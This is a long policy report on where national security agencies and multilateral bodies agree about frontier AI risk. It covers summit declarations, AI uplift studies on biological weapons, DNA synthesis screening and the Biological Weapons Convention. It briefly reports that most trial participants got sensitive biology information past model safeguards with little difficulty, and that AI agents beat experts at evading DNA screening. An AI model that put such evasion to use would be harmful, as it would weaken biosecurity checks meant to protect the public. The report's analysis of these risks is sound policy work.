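# Where national security agencies and multilateral bodies agree on frontier AI risk

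## Who the bodies are and what counts as agreement

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so this year's frontier model is soon an ordinary one. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes the frontier as highly capable models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed on this description at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023.

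In this report, "national security agencies" means a state's intelligence, defence, cyber and nuclear bodies, and the government institutes that test AI models alongside them. "Multilateral bodies" means organisations and processes involving many states: the United Nations, the EU, the OECD (a policy and statistics organisation of mostly rich democracies), the G7 group of large advanced economies, and the AI summits that began at Bletchley.

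Officials at national security agencies and multilateral bodies name some of the same dangers. One is biological misuse, the use of a model to help make or spread a biological weapon. Another is the theft of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's consent. A third is loss of control, in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

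### Agencies built for advantage

In Washington, the Treasury and two security agencies lead on frontier models. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian ones. President Trump gave them the job on 2 June 2026 in the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. They are to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

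So "frontier model" has a narrower meaning in American practice than it had at Bletchley. Under the order's wording, a model with expert knowledge of virology but mediocre hacking skills would not qualify. The threshold is also secret, so it is hard to share beyond a small group of people with security clearance.

A centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does the US government's unclassified testing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has since changed its name again. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that a September order had made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term. NIST's page for the centre is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though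 it still lists work under the old initials.

The centre evaluates commercial models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons"; loss of control is not among the examples. Its mission also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring American dominance of international standards. The US body whose testing work most resembles what multilateral forums call for is therefore instructed to resist much of what those forums might produce.

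Britain's counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It changed its name days after the Paris summit, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The National Cyber Security Centre is a public-facing part of Britain's intelligence services. It belongs to the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and advises companies on protecting their systems.

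China has no single equivalent. The Ministry of State Security runs foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence, while the Cyberspace Administration of China polices online content and writes many of the rules for AI services. The Cyberspace Administration also does diplomacy, and was due to host a high-level forum on AI in July 2026, during China's year as chair of the Asia-Pacific trade grouping APEC (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Brookings Institution). According to the Brookings notes, participants at a closed meeting that month remarked that the risk categories of the international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law. They disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before someone produced evidence of human-level AI. These remarks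 are anonymous impressions.

### Bodies built for inclusion

In August 2025, UN member states created the newest multilateral bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, through the General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Members elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The Panel writes one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

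The Dialogue is a yearly meeting of up to two days, open to governments, companies and civil society. Its stated purposes are to help AI serve the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. Its agenda ranges from human rights to open-source software.

The first co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. They published the Panel's *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. Tanner and colleagues note that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

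In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations, describes an earlier dispute over whether governments should be able to guide the Panel. His side wanted a limited way for them to do so, and richer states opposed any. Both sides wanted to keep large technology companies at a distance, though four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for one.

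The Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote. Six months later the United States insisted on a recorded vote over the Panel's membership and lost 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with Russia and China.

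Unlike the other multilateral bodies, the EU makes binding law. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises them. The OECD and the G7 rely on persuasion. Under the Hiroshima Process, G7 governments wrote a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, with a framework for the companies to report how they manage risk. Officials updated the framework in May 2026, but the G7 leaders left it out of their texts the following month.

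Agreement between the two groups is surprising given their mandates. American agencies are meant to keep a lead over adversaries, while the UN bodies are meant to spread the benefits of AI and protect rights. The Assembly also limited the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain, which excludes much of what security agencies do. The two groups most likely still agree because the dangers they share come largely from commercial models, and in the biological case from private criminals as much as from armies, which makes them both civilian and security concerns.

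The camps also overlap. The UK runs a testing institute with a security mandate and voted for the UN Panel. China has powerful security ministries, but it also asks the UN to treat capacity-building, meaning help for poorer states to develop and use AI, as a "core issue", and it is building its own multilateral organisation.

### Who signed and who refused

Agreement at the AI summits has been unsteady. The United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria were among the countries that joined the Bletchley Declaration. It named "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" as sources of risk, with particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. It committed no country to specific action and did not mention the theft of model weights.

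Governments agreed on sharper wording at Seoul in May 2024, but China was no longer among the signatories. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. Both texts are in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers described a capability as severe if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in getting chemical or biological weapons, or if it would let a model evade human oversight. They also planned to identify thresholds of severe risk and aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit. China attended the ministers' session but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

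At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. CSIS lists the declaration's concrete actions as a public-interest AI platform, work on environmental impact and a network of observatories on jobs, with no risk threshold among them. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The Americans reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity and the environment, while a British spokesperson said the text did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security".

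Almost everyone signed on again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives the final tally, and the endorsers include the United States, China, Britain and Russia. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) reproduces the text, in which governments "take note" of voluntary initiatives and recognise "the importance of security in AI systems". The declaration does not mention biological weapons, stolen weights or loss of control. Four summits are a small sample, but the most specific language about danger came from the meeting whose text China did not join, and the most widely endorsed text has none.

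By the summer of 2026 the United States and China were gathering separate groups. In late June the State Department held a summit of Pax Silica, its initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, where the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on a pro-growth approach to AI. The first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was open to all 193 UN members, but the United States took part only at working level. Later that month, in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the Brookings meeting observed that the organization had no Western members and few African ones, and thought it was more about optics than commitments. Several also doubted Pax Silica because it had no public framework or roadmap.

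### Four steps of agreement

Diplomats use the word "agreement" for all of these texts, so it barely helps to compare them. A four-step scale separates the cases. Suppose two rival governments, Arden and Belmar, both fear that an AI model could be used to black out a city.

1. **Naming the same risk.** Each government writes in its own strategy that AI attacks on power grids are a danger. They need not have spoken to each other.
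2. **Sharing a definition or threshold.** They agree that a model is dangerous if, without human help, it can seize control of a particular simulated substation in one attempt out of ten.
3. **Sharing a practice.** Engineers in both capitals run that simulation on new models, and each side telephones the other when a model crosses the line.
4. **Accepting a duty the other side can check.** Each government promises to keep such models off the market, and lets the other's engineers visit and rerun the test.

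The third and fourth steps of the example rest on a technical agreement, which commits the parties to a specified measurement, procedure or safeguard that technical staff carry out. A pledge to promote trustworthy AI is not a technical agreement. The fourth step, the highest, also requires verification, meaning any way for one party to check that another is keeping its word, such as the visits in the example. A treaty that imposes a grave duty but provides no way to check compliance falls short of the fourth step.

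Governments do not always take these steps in order. Two governments can set up a telephone line without agreeing on a threshold for using it, and the line still counts as a practice. Bletchley reached the first step. At Seoul, ministers planned to reach the second by agreeing on thresholds and the third by sharing evaluation datasets, but the Paris declaration that followed contained no thresholds. The New Delhi text does not reach the first step on any of the three dangers.

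Durability is separate from an arrangement's height on the scale. An arrangement is durable if the parties still carry it out after ten years and at least one serious political crisis. No AI agreement could pass this test yet, since the Bletchley Declaration is only three years old. Evidence about what lasts has to come from older rivalries.

### Whose dangers come first

Many governments would object to the whole exercise, on the grounds that spending scarce diplomatic time on bioweapons and stolen weights addresses the fears of the few states that build frontier models. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to UN Panel figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian diplomat who co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue, said in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance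 amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) that developing countries worry about a divide from which they might never recover. The consultations before Geneva drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

One reply is that catastrophic harm would not stay in rich countries. Bengio told the same interviewers that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause such harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users". Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Indonesia signed the Seoul ministers' statement, including its passages on weapons and human oversight, so the concern is not only a Western one. The summit record also does not show security displacing development. After Seoul, the language on severe risk disappeared, and the New Delhi text focused on access, skills and infrastructure.

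This reply is more convincing for some dangers than for others. An engineered epidemic would probably hit countries with weak hospitals hardest, which gives them a direct stake in preventing one. Support for guarding model weights is harder to win. Participants at the Brookings meeting thought that much of China's help to poorer countries has come through models whose weights anyone may download, and a government that depends on those models may see restrictions on weights as a threat to its own access. The objection also applies to the upper steps of the scale. A state with no testing laboratory can sign a declaration, but it cannot run the shared test or check anyone else's, so without capacity-building the third and fourth steps would be open only to states that already have the expertise.

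## Help with biological weapons

Since July 2025, officials in Washington, Brussels and Beijing, and the scientists on the UN's AI panel, have warned in writing that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. But they have different ideas of what that help would look like, and they have not settled how much would be too much.

### The wording

The warnings come from very different kinds of author. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* lists policies that the White House recommends to federal agencies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by outside experts and published the same month, gives companies a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission summed up its concern in a press release quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

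In September 2025, a technical standards body and the national computer emergency response centre, both under China's Cyberspace Administration, released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Universities, research laboratories and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

| Text | Wording of the danger | Main remedy |
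|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens" | Screening of DNA orders; government tests of frontier models |
| European Commission on the Code of Practice, July 2025 | Risks "including lowering barriers for the development of chemical or biological weapons" | Developers assess and reduce the risk |
| China's Framework 2.0, September 2025 | "extremist groups and terrorists may be able to acquire relevant knowledge" | Keeping sensitive data out of training |
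| UN Panel's report, July 2026 | "potential assistance for private actors in the proliferation of biological or other threats" | None, because the Panel may not prescribe policy |

These passages contain no accusation that a government wants to use a chatbot in a weapons programme. That probably makes agreement easier, since diplomats risk little by condemning terrorists.

The Chinese drafters were worried about the knowledge models acquire in training. Companies train models on very broad data, which may include the foundations of weapons science, as China Daily reported from the Framework, and the drafters want that material left out. This resembles how Beijing already handles political speech, and Sheehan and Singer describe control of sensitive content as the main force behind China's binding AI rules. The White House was more concerned with what a person could physically make, so it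 proposed testing what models can do and checking who buys DNA.

The Chinese Framework warns of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" that bear on missiles and weapons of mass destruction. Here, the phrase refers to knowledge escaping control. Western officials normally use "loss of control" for an AI system that people can no longer direct, a danger the Framework's appendix also discusses. A search for matching terms would therefore count this warning as an agreement when it isn't one.

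The categories also differ slightly. According to the Dutch non-profit ALLAI (2025), the EU Code singles out four kinds of risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk, loss of control and cyber offence. American officials add explosives to the CBRN list, and Chinese officials add missiles.

The multilateral texts are also less independent of one another than they look, and they agree partly because the same people wrote for them. Yoshua Bengio, the UN Panel's co-chair, also chaired one of the working groups behind the EU Code's safety chapter. He led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science published in February that includes a section on biological and chemical risks. About 100 experts contributed to it, and the UK AI Security Institute was its secretariat. The commentary *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) found a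 "fundamental shift in AI's relationship with biological research" between the report's 2025 and 2026 editions.

The EU's AI Act sets a numerical threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations for the computing used to train a model. The threshold isn't specific to biology, and training compute is a poor measure of a model's knowledge of virology. The Code's chairs expected its systemic-risk duties to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. The American threshold covers only hacking, while Chinese officials propose to grade AI risks by a system's level of intelligence, its application and the scale of its use.

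The Seoul ministers referred to models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors", but did not say how to test for this. Developers set their own thresholds, and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI pointed out that they do so without standardised evaluation or outside verification.

### Measuring the help

A phrase like "meaningfully assist" is useful only if someone can measure assistance. Researchers measure it as uplift, which is how much better a person does with a model than without it. The comparison group usually has ordinary internet access, because an attacker would have that anyway.

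The cheapest method is an exam, in which specialists write hard questions and evaluators put them to the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that the leading model outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks for practical help with laboratory problems. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots, and "in silico" means on a computer.) But an exam does not test whether a beginner would know what to ask the model or notice a wrong answer.

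Comparing people who have access to models with people who don't addresses part of that problem. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, all done on paper or on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between using several leading models and using the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific and programming backgrounds, and each typically did one long task under one of the two conditions. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores.

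The multiplier describes accuracy on written and computer tasks, not the odds of producing a weapon. Participants knew whether they had a model, and some already had experience of testing models or writing prompts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes a question, so their scores are not the best an expert could do. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that practised users could get better results from them. Despite the companies' safeguards, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

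Companies run similar comparisons before release, and the results have changed over time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a randomised exercise from 2024 in which teams playing attackers did no significantly better with a model and web search than with web search alone. Anthropic also found no significant gain that year, in a trial with 30 experts. It later measured an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, the company's trials contributed to its decision to put Opus 4 under stricter safety rules, a rare case in which a developer's measurement visibly affected how it released a model.

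The choice of comparison group can decide a trial's result. The AI company Reflection tested whether novices planned better with its new Beam model than with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but included no group that had only the internet. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The report also noted a small sample, a significant outlier and a lack of statistical significance, so the trial cannot really support that conclusion. In addition, if every developer compares its model only with the last one, each increase in help can look harmless while the total help available keeps rising.

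Laboratory trials are the most expensive, because people have to do the work at a bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked without guidance for eight weeks on five tasks that stood in for stages of a difficult virology procedure. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

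Only four of the 77 participants with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The model group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent of the other group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a novice with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without it. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

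Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, and much weaker evidence against a moderate one.

### Doubts about the danger

Sceptics can point to the gap between answering exam questions and doing laboratory work, which depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing and that a chatbot struggles to put into words. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives birth to biological weapons", 2026), in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that many scientists consider current protections adequate. In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina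 wondered whether AI leaders' talk of human extinction was partly hype before a stock market listing, and guessed that the truth was somewhere in the middle.

The dispute is largely about why the novices in the laboratory failed. Better models will help if the obstacle was bad advice, but may not help much if it was a lack of practical skill. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think tank RAND reviewed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, and that the 2026 models were more accurate than those from mid-2025 (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Bad advice is therefore probably a smaller obstacle now than when the trial ended.

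A second reply is that inexperience never did much to prevent misuse. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Focusing on complete novices may also be a mistake. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with some university training in biology may gain more from a model because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, recounts that in September 2026 Anthropic described five worrying cases in which scientists used its Claude models for biological research.

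SecureBio researchers co-wrote the study that found the fourfold gain, the reanalysis of the laboratory trial and the essay on tacit knowledge, so much of the case for concern comes from one organisation that works to prevent biological attacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, helped fund the laboratory trial, but the funders had no authority over its design.

The British evidence is mixed. Ken McCallum, head of the domestic intelligence service MI5, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the biological weapons threat. The UK AI Security Institute found that models had become better at biology questions but still struggled with a complete design task, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

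The sceptics are right that none of these studies shows a novice getting close to a weapon. Their case is weaker if they treat a trial of mid-2025 models as conclusive at the end of 2026. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, and such results should settle more than further exams would.

### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which officials call nucleic acid synthesis screening, makes sense whoever is right about uplift, because it controls a material rather than an AI model. Many laboratories buy DNA made to order from commercial suppliers, who can check an order before it ships, whether the customer's ideas came from a chatbot or a textbook.

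Suppose a vaccine laboratory at a Danish university orders a genetic sequence. The supplier first checks whether the university exists, whether the buyer works there and whether the delivery address fits. Software then compares the sequence with a list of "sequences of concern", which come from dangerous organisms or toxins. If nothing matches, the order goes ahead.

If something does match, a trained employee reviews the order. Vaccine researchers, for example, have good reason to work on dangerous viruses, so the employee asks what the DNA is for and whether the laboratory can handle it safely, then releases the order, refuses it or alerts the authorities. The supplier also keeps a record. The open letter in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* stresses recordkeeping because it lets investigators trace a threat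 even when no single order looked suspicious.

False alarms are a real burden in screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. In September 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy revised its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) so that suppliers need not verify a customer's legitimacy when a listed sequence poses no known risk of disease or poisoning.

American administrations of both parties have moved towards firmer rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The health department published recommendations in 2010 and updated them in 2023, but could not enforce them, according to CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*. President Biden then required recipients of federal research funding to buy from suppliers that screen. The Trump administration's Action Plan goes further. It calls for enforcement instead of relying on suppliers' word, and for a system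 through which suppliers would share data on suspicious customers. It also plans for work with allies to spread screening abroad.

Funding conditions do not apply to buyers who take no federal money. President Trump ordered officials to draft legislative proposals within 180 days, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged Congress to cover research without federal funding as well in its *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025). A bill from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require every company selling to American customers to screen orders. It would also set up audits and adversarial tests, in which inspectors try to get a bad order through, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*.

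Industry has reasons to want a law requiring screening. More than 30 leading suppliers have committed to screening voluntarily, but the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) argues that a voluntary system penalises them because competitors can skip the expense. GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* reports that the letter's organisers called their coalition a "rare moment of agreement" among groups that often disagree.

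The European Commission has also written screening into its biotechnology bill, according to ARI (2026). Screening is therefore where American policy and a multilateral body's policy come closest to sharing a concrete procedure. China's Framework 2.0 instead calls for filtering training data, which would not stop a buyer who already knows what to order.

AI may also weaken screening. Software that works from a list can only recognise what resembles an entry on it. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* predicts that such systems will probably miss AI-generated biological agents over time, and recommends screening tools that use AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have already outperformed the median human expert on a test of evading screening. A law that only required suppliers to consult today's lists could be out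 of date within a few years, which is a good argument for the adversarial tests in the Cotton–Klobuchar bill.

### Who has to do what

Governments have written far more guidance than law on this subject. The EU has gone furthest on AI models. Its Code is voluntary but helps companies meet binding duties in the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks even if they don't sign the Code.

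In the United States, safeguards on frontier models are mostly voluntary and DNA screening requirements do not cover the whole private market, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. Even where the United States and Europe fear the same event, they place duties on different groups. The strongest US measure has been conditions on research funding, which apply to buyers of DNA, while the strongest European measure applies to AI developers.

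Britain's contribution in 2026 consisted of MI5's warning and the AI Security Institute's test results, neither of which binds companies. China's Framework 2.0 is not binding either, but its guidance may soon become so. Ten days after its release, the standards committee invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does.

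The World Health Organization has issued only guidance in this area. Its 2022 framework for responsible use of the life sciences predates the widespread use of chatbots and covers dangerous biological research in general. Researchers still cite it in warnings about language models, such as *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026).

### On the four steps

National security agencies and multilateral bodies firmly agree that AI help with biological weapons is a risk, which is the first step on the scale. This agreement extends to direct contact between the US and China. After the two presidents met in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said their governments would work on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) lists biological weapons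 among a few topics for these talks, but advises both sides not to seek formal commitments.

Scholars had done some of the preparatory work. Tsinghua University's security centre discussed the misuse of AI by non-state actors with the Brookings Institution in Munich that February. The following month it published a collection on the subject, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026).

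The second step, a shared definition or threshold, is still missing, and the Seoul phrase remains the nearest attempt. The measurement studies help explain why. The same generation of models produced a fourfold gain on computer-based tasks but no clear gain in laboratory work, so governments could cite evidence for either a strict or a loose limit.

Some practices have started before the definitions are settled. DNA suppliers in an industry consortium already screen orders, and government institutes have tested models together, so parts of the third step exist without the second. However, screening is mostly a shared industry practice, and governments have not yet made commitments to each other on it. The fourth step is absent. States have banned biological weapons by treaty but have no inspectors to check compliance. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, finds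 existing security regimes unequipped for AI-enabled biological threats and wants an official international forum on the subject.

To reach the third step on screening, governments would need a routine of their own, such as alerting each other when a supplier refuses a suspicious order. The Action Plan's data-sharing proposal would connect suppliers. A buyer refused by a participating company could still try a foreign supplier that doesn't participate.

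## The Biological Weapons Convention, agreed without inspection

The Biological Weapons Convention is the nearest precedent for an agreement on AI and biological weapons. Governments signed it in April 1972, and it came into force in 1975. Its 189 parties (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*) may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons, but they do not have to admit inspectors.

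### What the two blocs thought they were giving up

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 already banned the use of biological weapons in war, but states could still make and keep them. Some, including the Soviet Union, had reserved the right to retaliate in kind. A wider ban became realistic on 25 November 1969, when President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons.

Britain, which no longer had a weapons programme either, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Until then diplomats had always negotiated over biological and chemical weapons together. Moscow opposed the idea at first but accepted it in 1971, and Soviet and American negotiators then settled the final wording between themselves. They cut the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site verification, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a summary published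 by the University of Maryland. Cross (2021) writes that American officials thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept any on-site checks.

The negotiators defined the banned material by its purpose. A party may hold germs or toxins only in kinds and amounts that it can justify by disease prevention, protection or some other peaceful use. A vaccine plant may therefore grow anthrax bacteria, but growing the same bacteria for a bomb is illegal. This wording remains useful because it covers organisms that nobody could have made in 1972. It also makes cheating hard to prove, because a visitor cannot tell from a tank what its owner intends to do with the contents. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

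The US biological weapons programme had just come to fruition after 25 years when the government ended it, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The article lists "unpredictable" effects among the official reasons for the decision. Since the United States had already decided to do without the weapons, it gave up little more by joining the treaty, which probably made the lack of inspectors easier to accept.

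Soviet leaders drew the opposite conclusion about the weapon's worth. According to Zilinskas (2016), *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the General Staff believed the military balance favoured the United States and was also building up forces on the Chinese border. Soviet biology had fallen behind the West's, and Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, seems to have realised that he could get money for genetic engineering by presenting it as a weapon. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never fund ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine. The Soviet documents are still secret, so much of this account comes from civilian scientists in the programme, who were not present when the leadership decided.

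Moscow also doubted that Nixon meant what he said. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons facilities that were being turned into cancer laboratories, and complained about the "superficiality" of the visit. The Americans had allowed the visit voluntarily, but the two governments had never agreed what a visitor needed to see to be satisfied.

### The secret programme and the visits

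The Soviet government had approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme before its diplomats signed the Convention. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the programme included five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants. Many of them belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business.

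In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a weapons facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and caused an outbreak. President Yeltsin later admitted that an accident at a military laboratory was responsible, according to the Jamestown Foundation. At the time, Western governments had no agreed way to investigate the outbreak. It alerted them to a possible weapons programme, but they organised no joint response, according to *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) by David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits that eventually followed.

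Those visits happened because Vladimir Pasechnik, who had worked at a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected in 1989 and told the West how large the programme was. President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited British and American experts to see four institutes in January 1991. The long negotiations over terms gave the hosts time to clean up. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said their milling machines were for grinding salt.

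In September 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with "unrestricted access, sampling, interviews with personnel, and audio and video taping", according to the US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). Russia would later make comparable visits to American and British sites. The three governments left visits to military facilities to a working group.

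On paper this reached the fourth step of the scale, a duty that the other side can check, but the checking lasted about six months. Teams visited four Russian sites in October 1993 and January 1994, and Russians visited three American sites and one British site in February and March 1994, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1999). The working group on military sites drafted rules that limited visits to two days and defined each site narrowly. Russia never gave what Kelly considered a full account of its past programme, and no team entered its military laboratories. The process ended in April 1996 with a letter from the Russian foreign minister that Washington didn't answer.

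Kelly still thought the effort worthwhile. The visits confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said, and they encouraged Yeltsin to admit in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. But the teams knew where to look only because defectors had told them, and they never found a "smoking gun".

The return visits did lasting damage in the United States. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would admit the Russians to two sites. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have compromised commercial interests, but he counted the hostile reaction of Pfizer, and later of the American pharmaceutical industry association, among the causes of what happened in 2001.

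### Trying to add inspectors afterwards

While the three governments were arranging their visits, the Convention's members asked a group of experts whether verification was technically possible. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) examined 21 measures. Some could be done remotely, such as satellite surveillance, monitoring of scientific publications and exchange of trade data. Others required visiting a site to interview staff, take samples or audit records. The experts agreed that no single measure could reliably separate banned from permitted work, but that some combinations would give useful information. They also noted that many measures depended on agreed lists of agents, which were hard to draw up.

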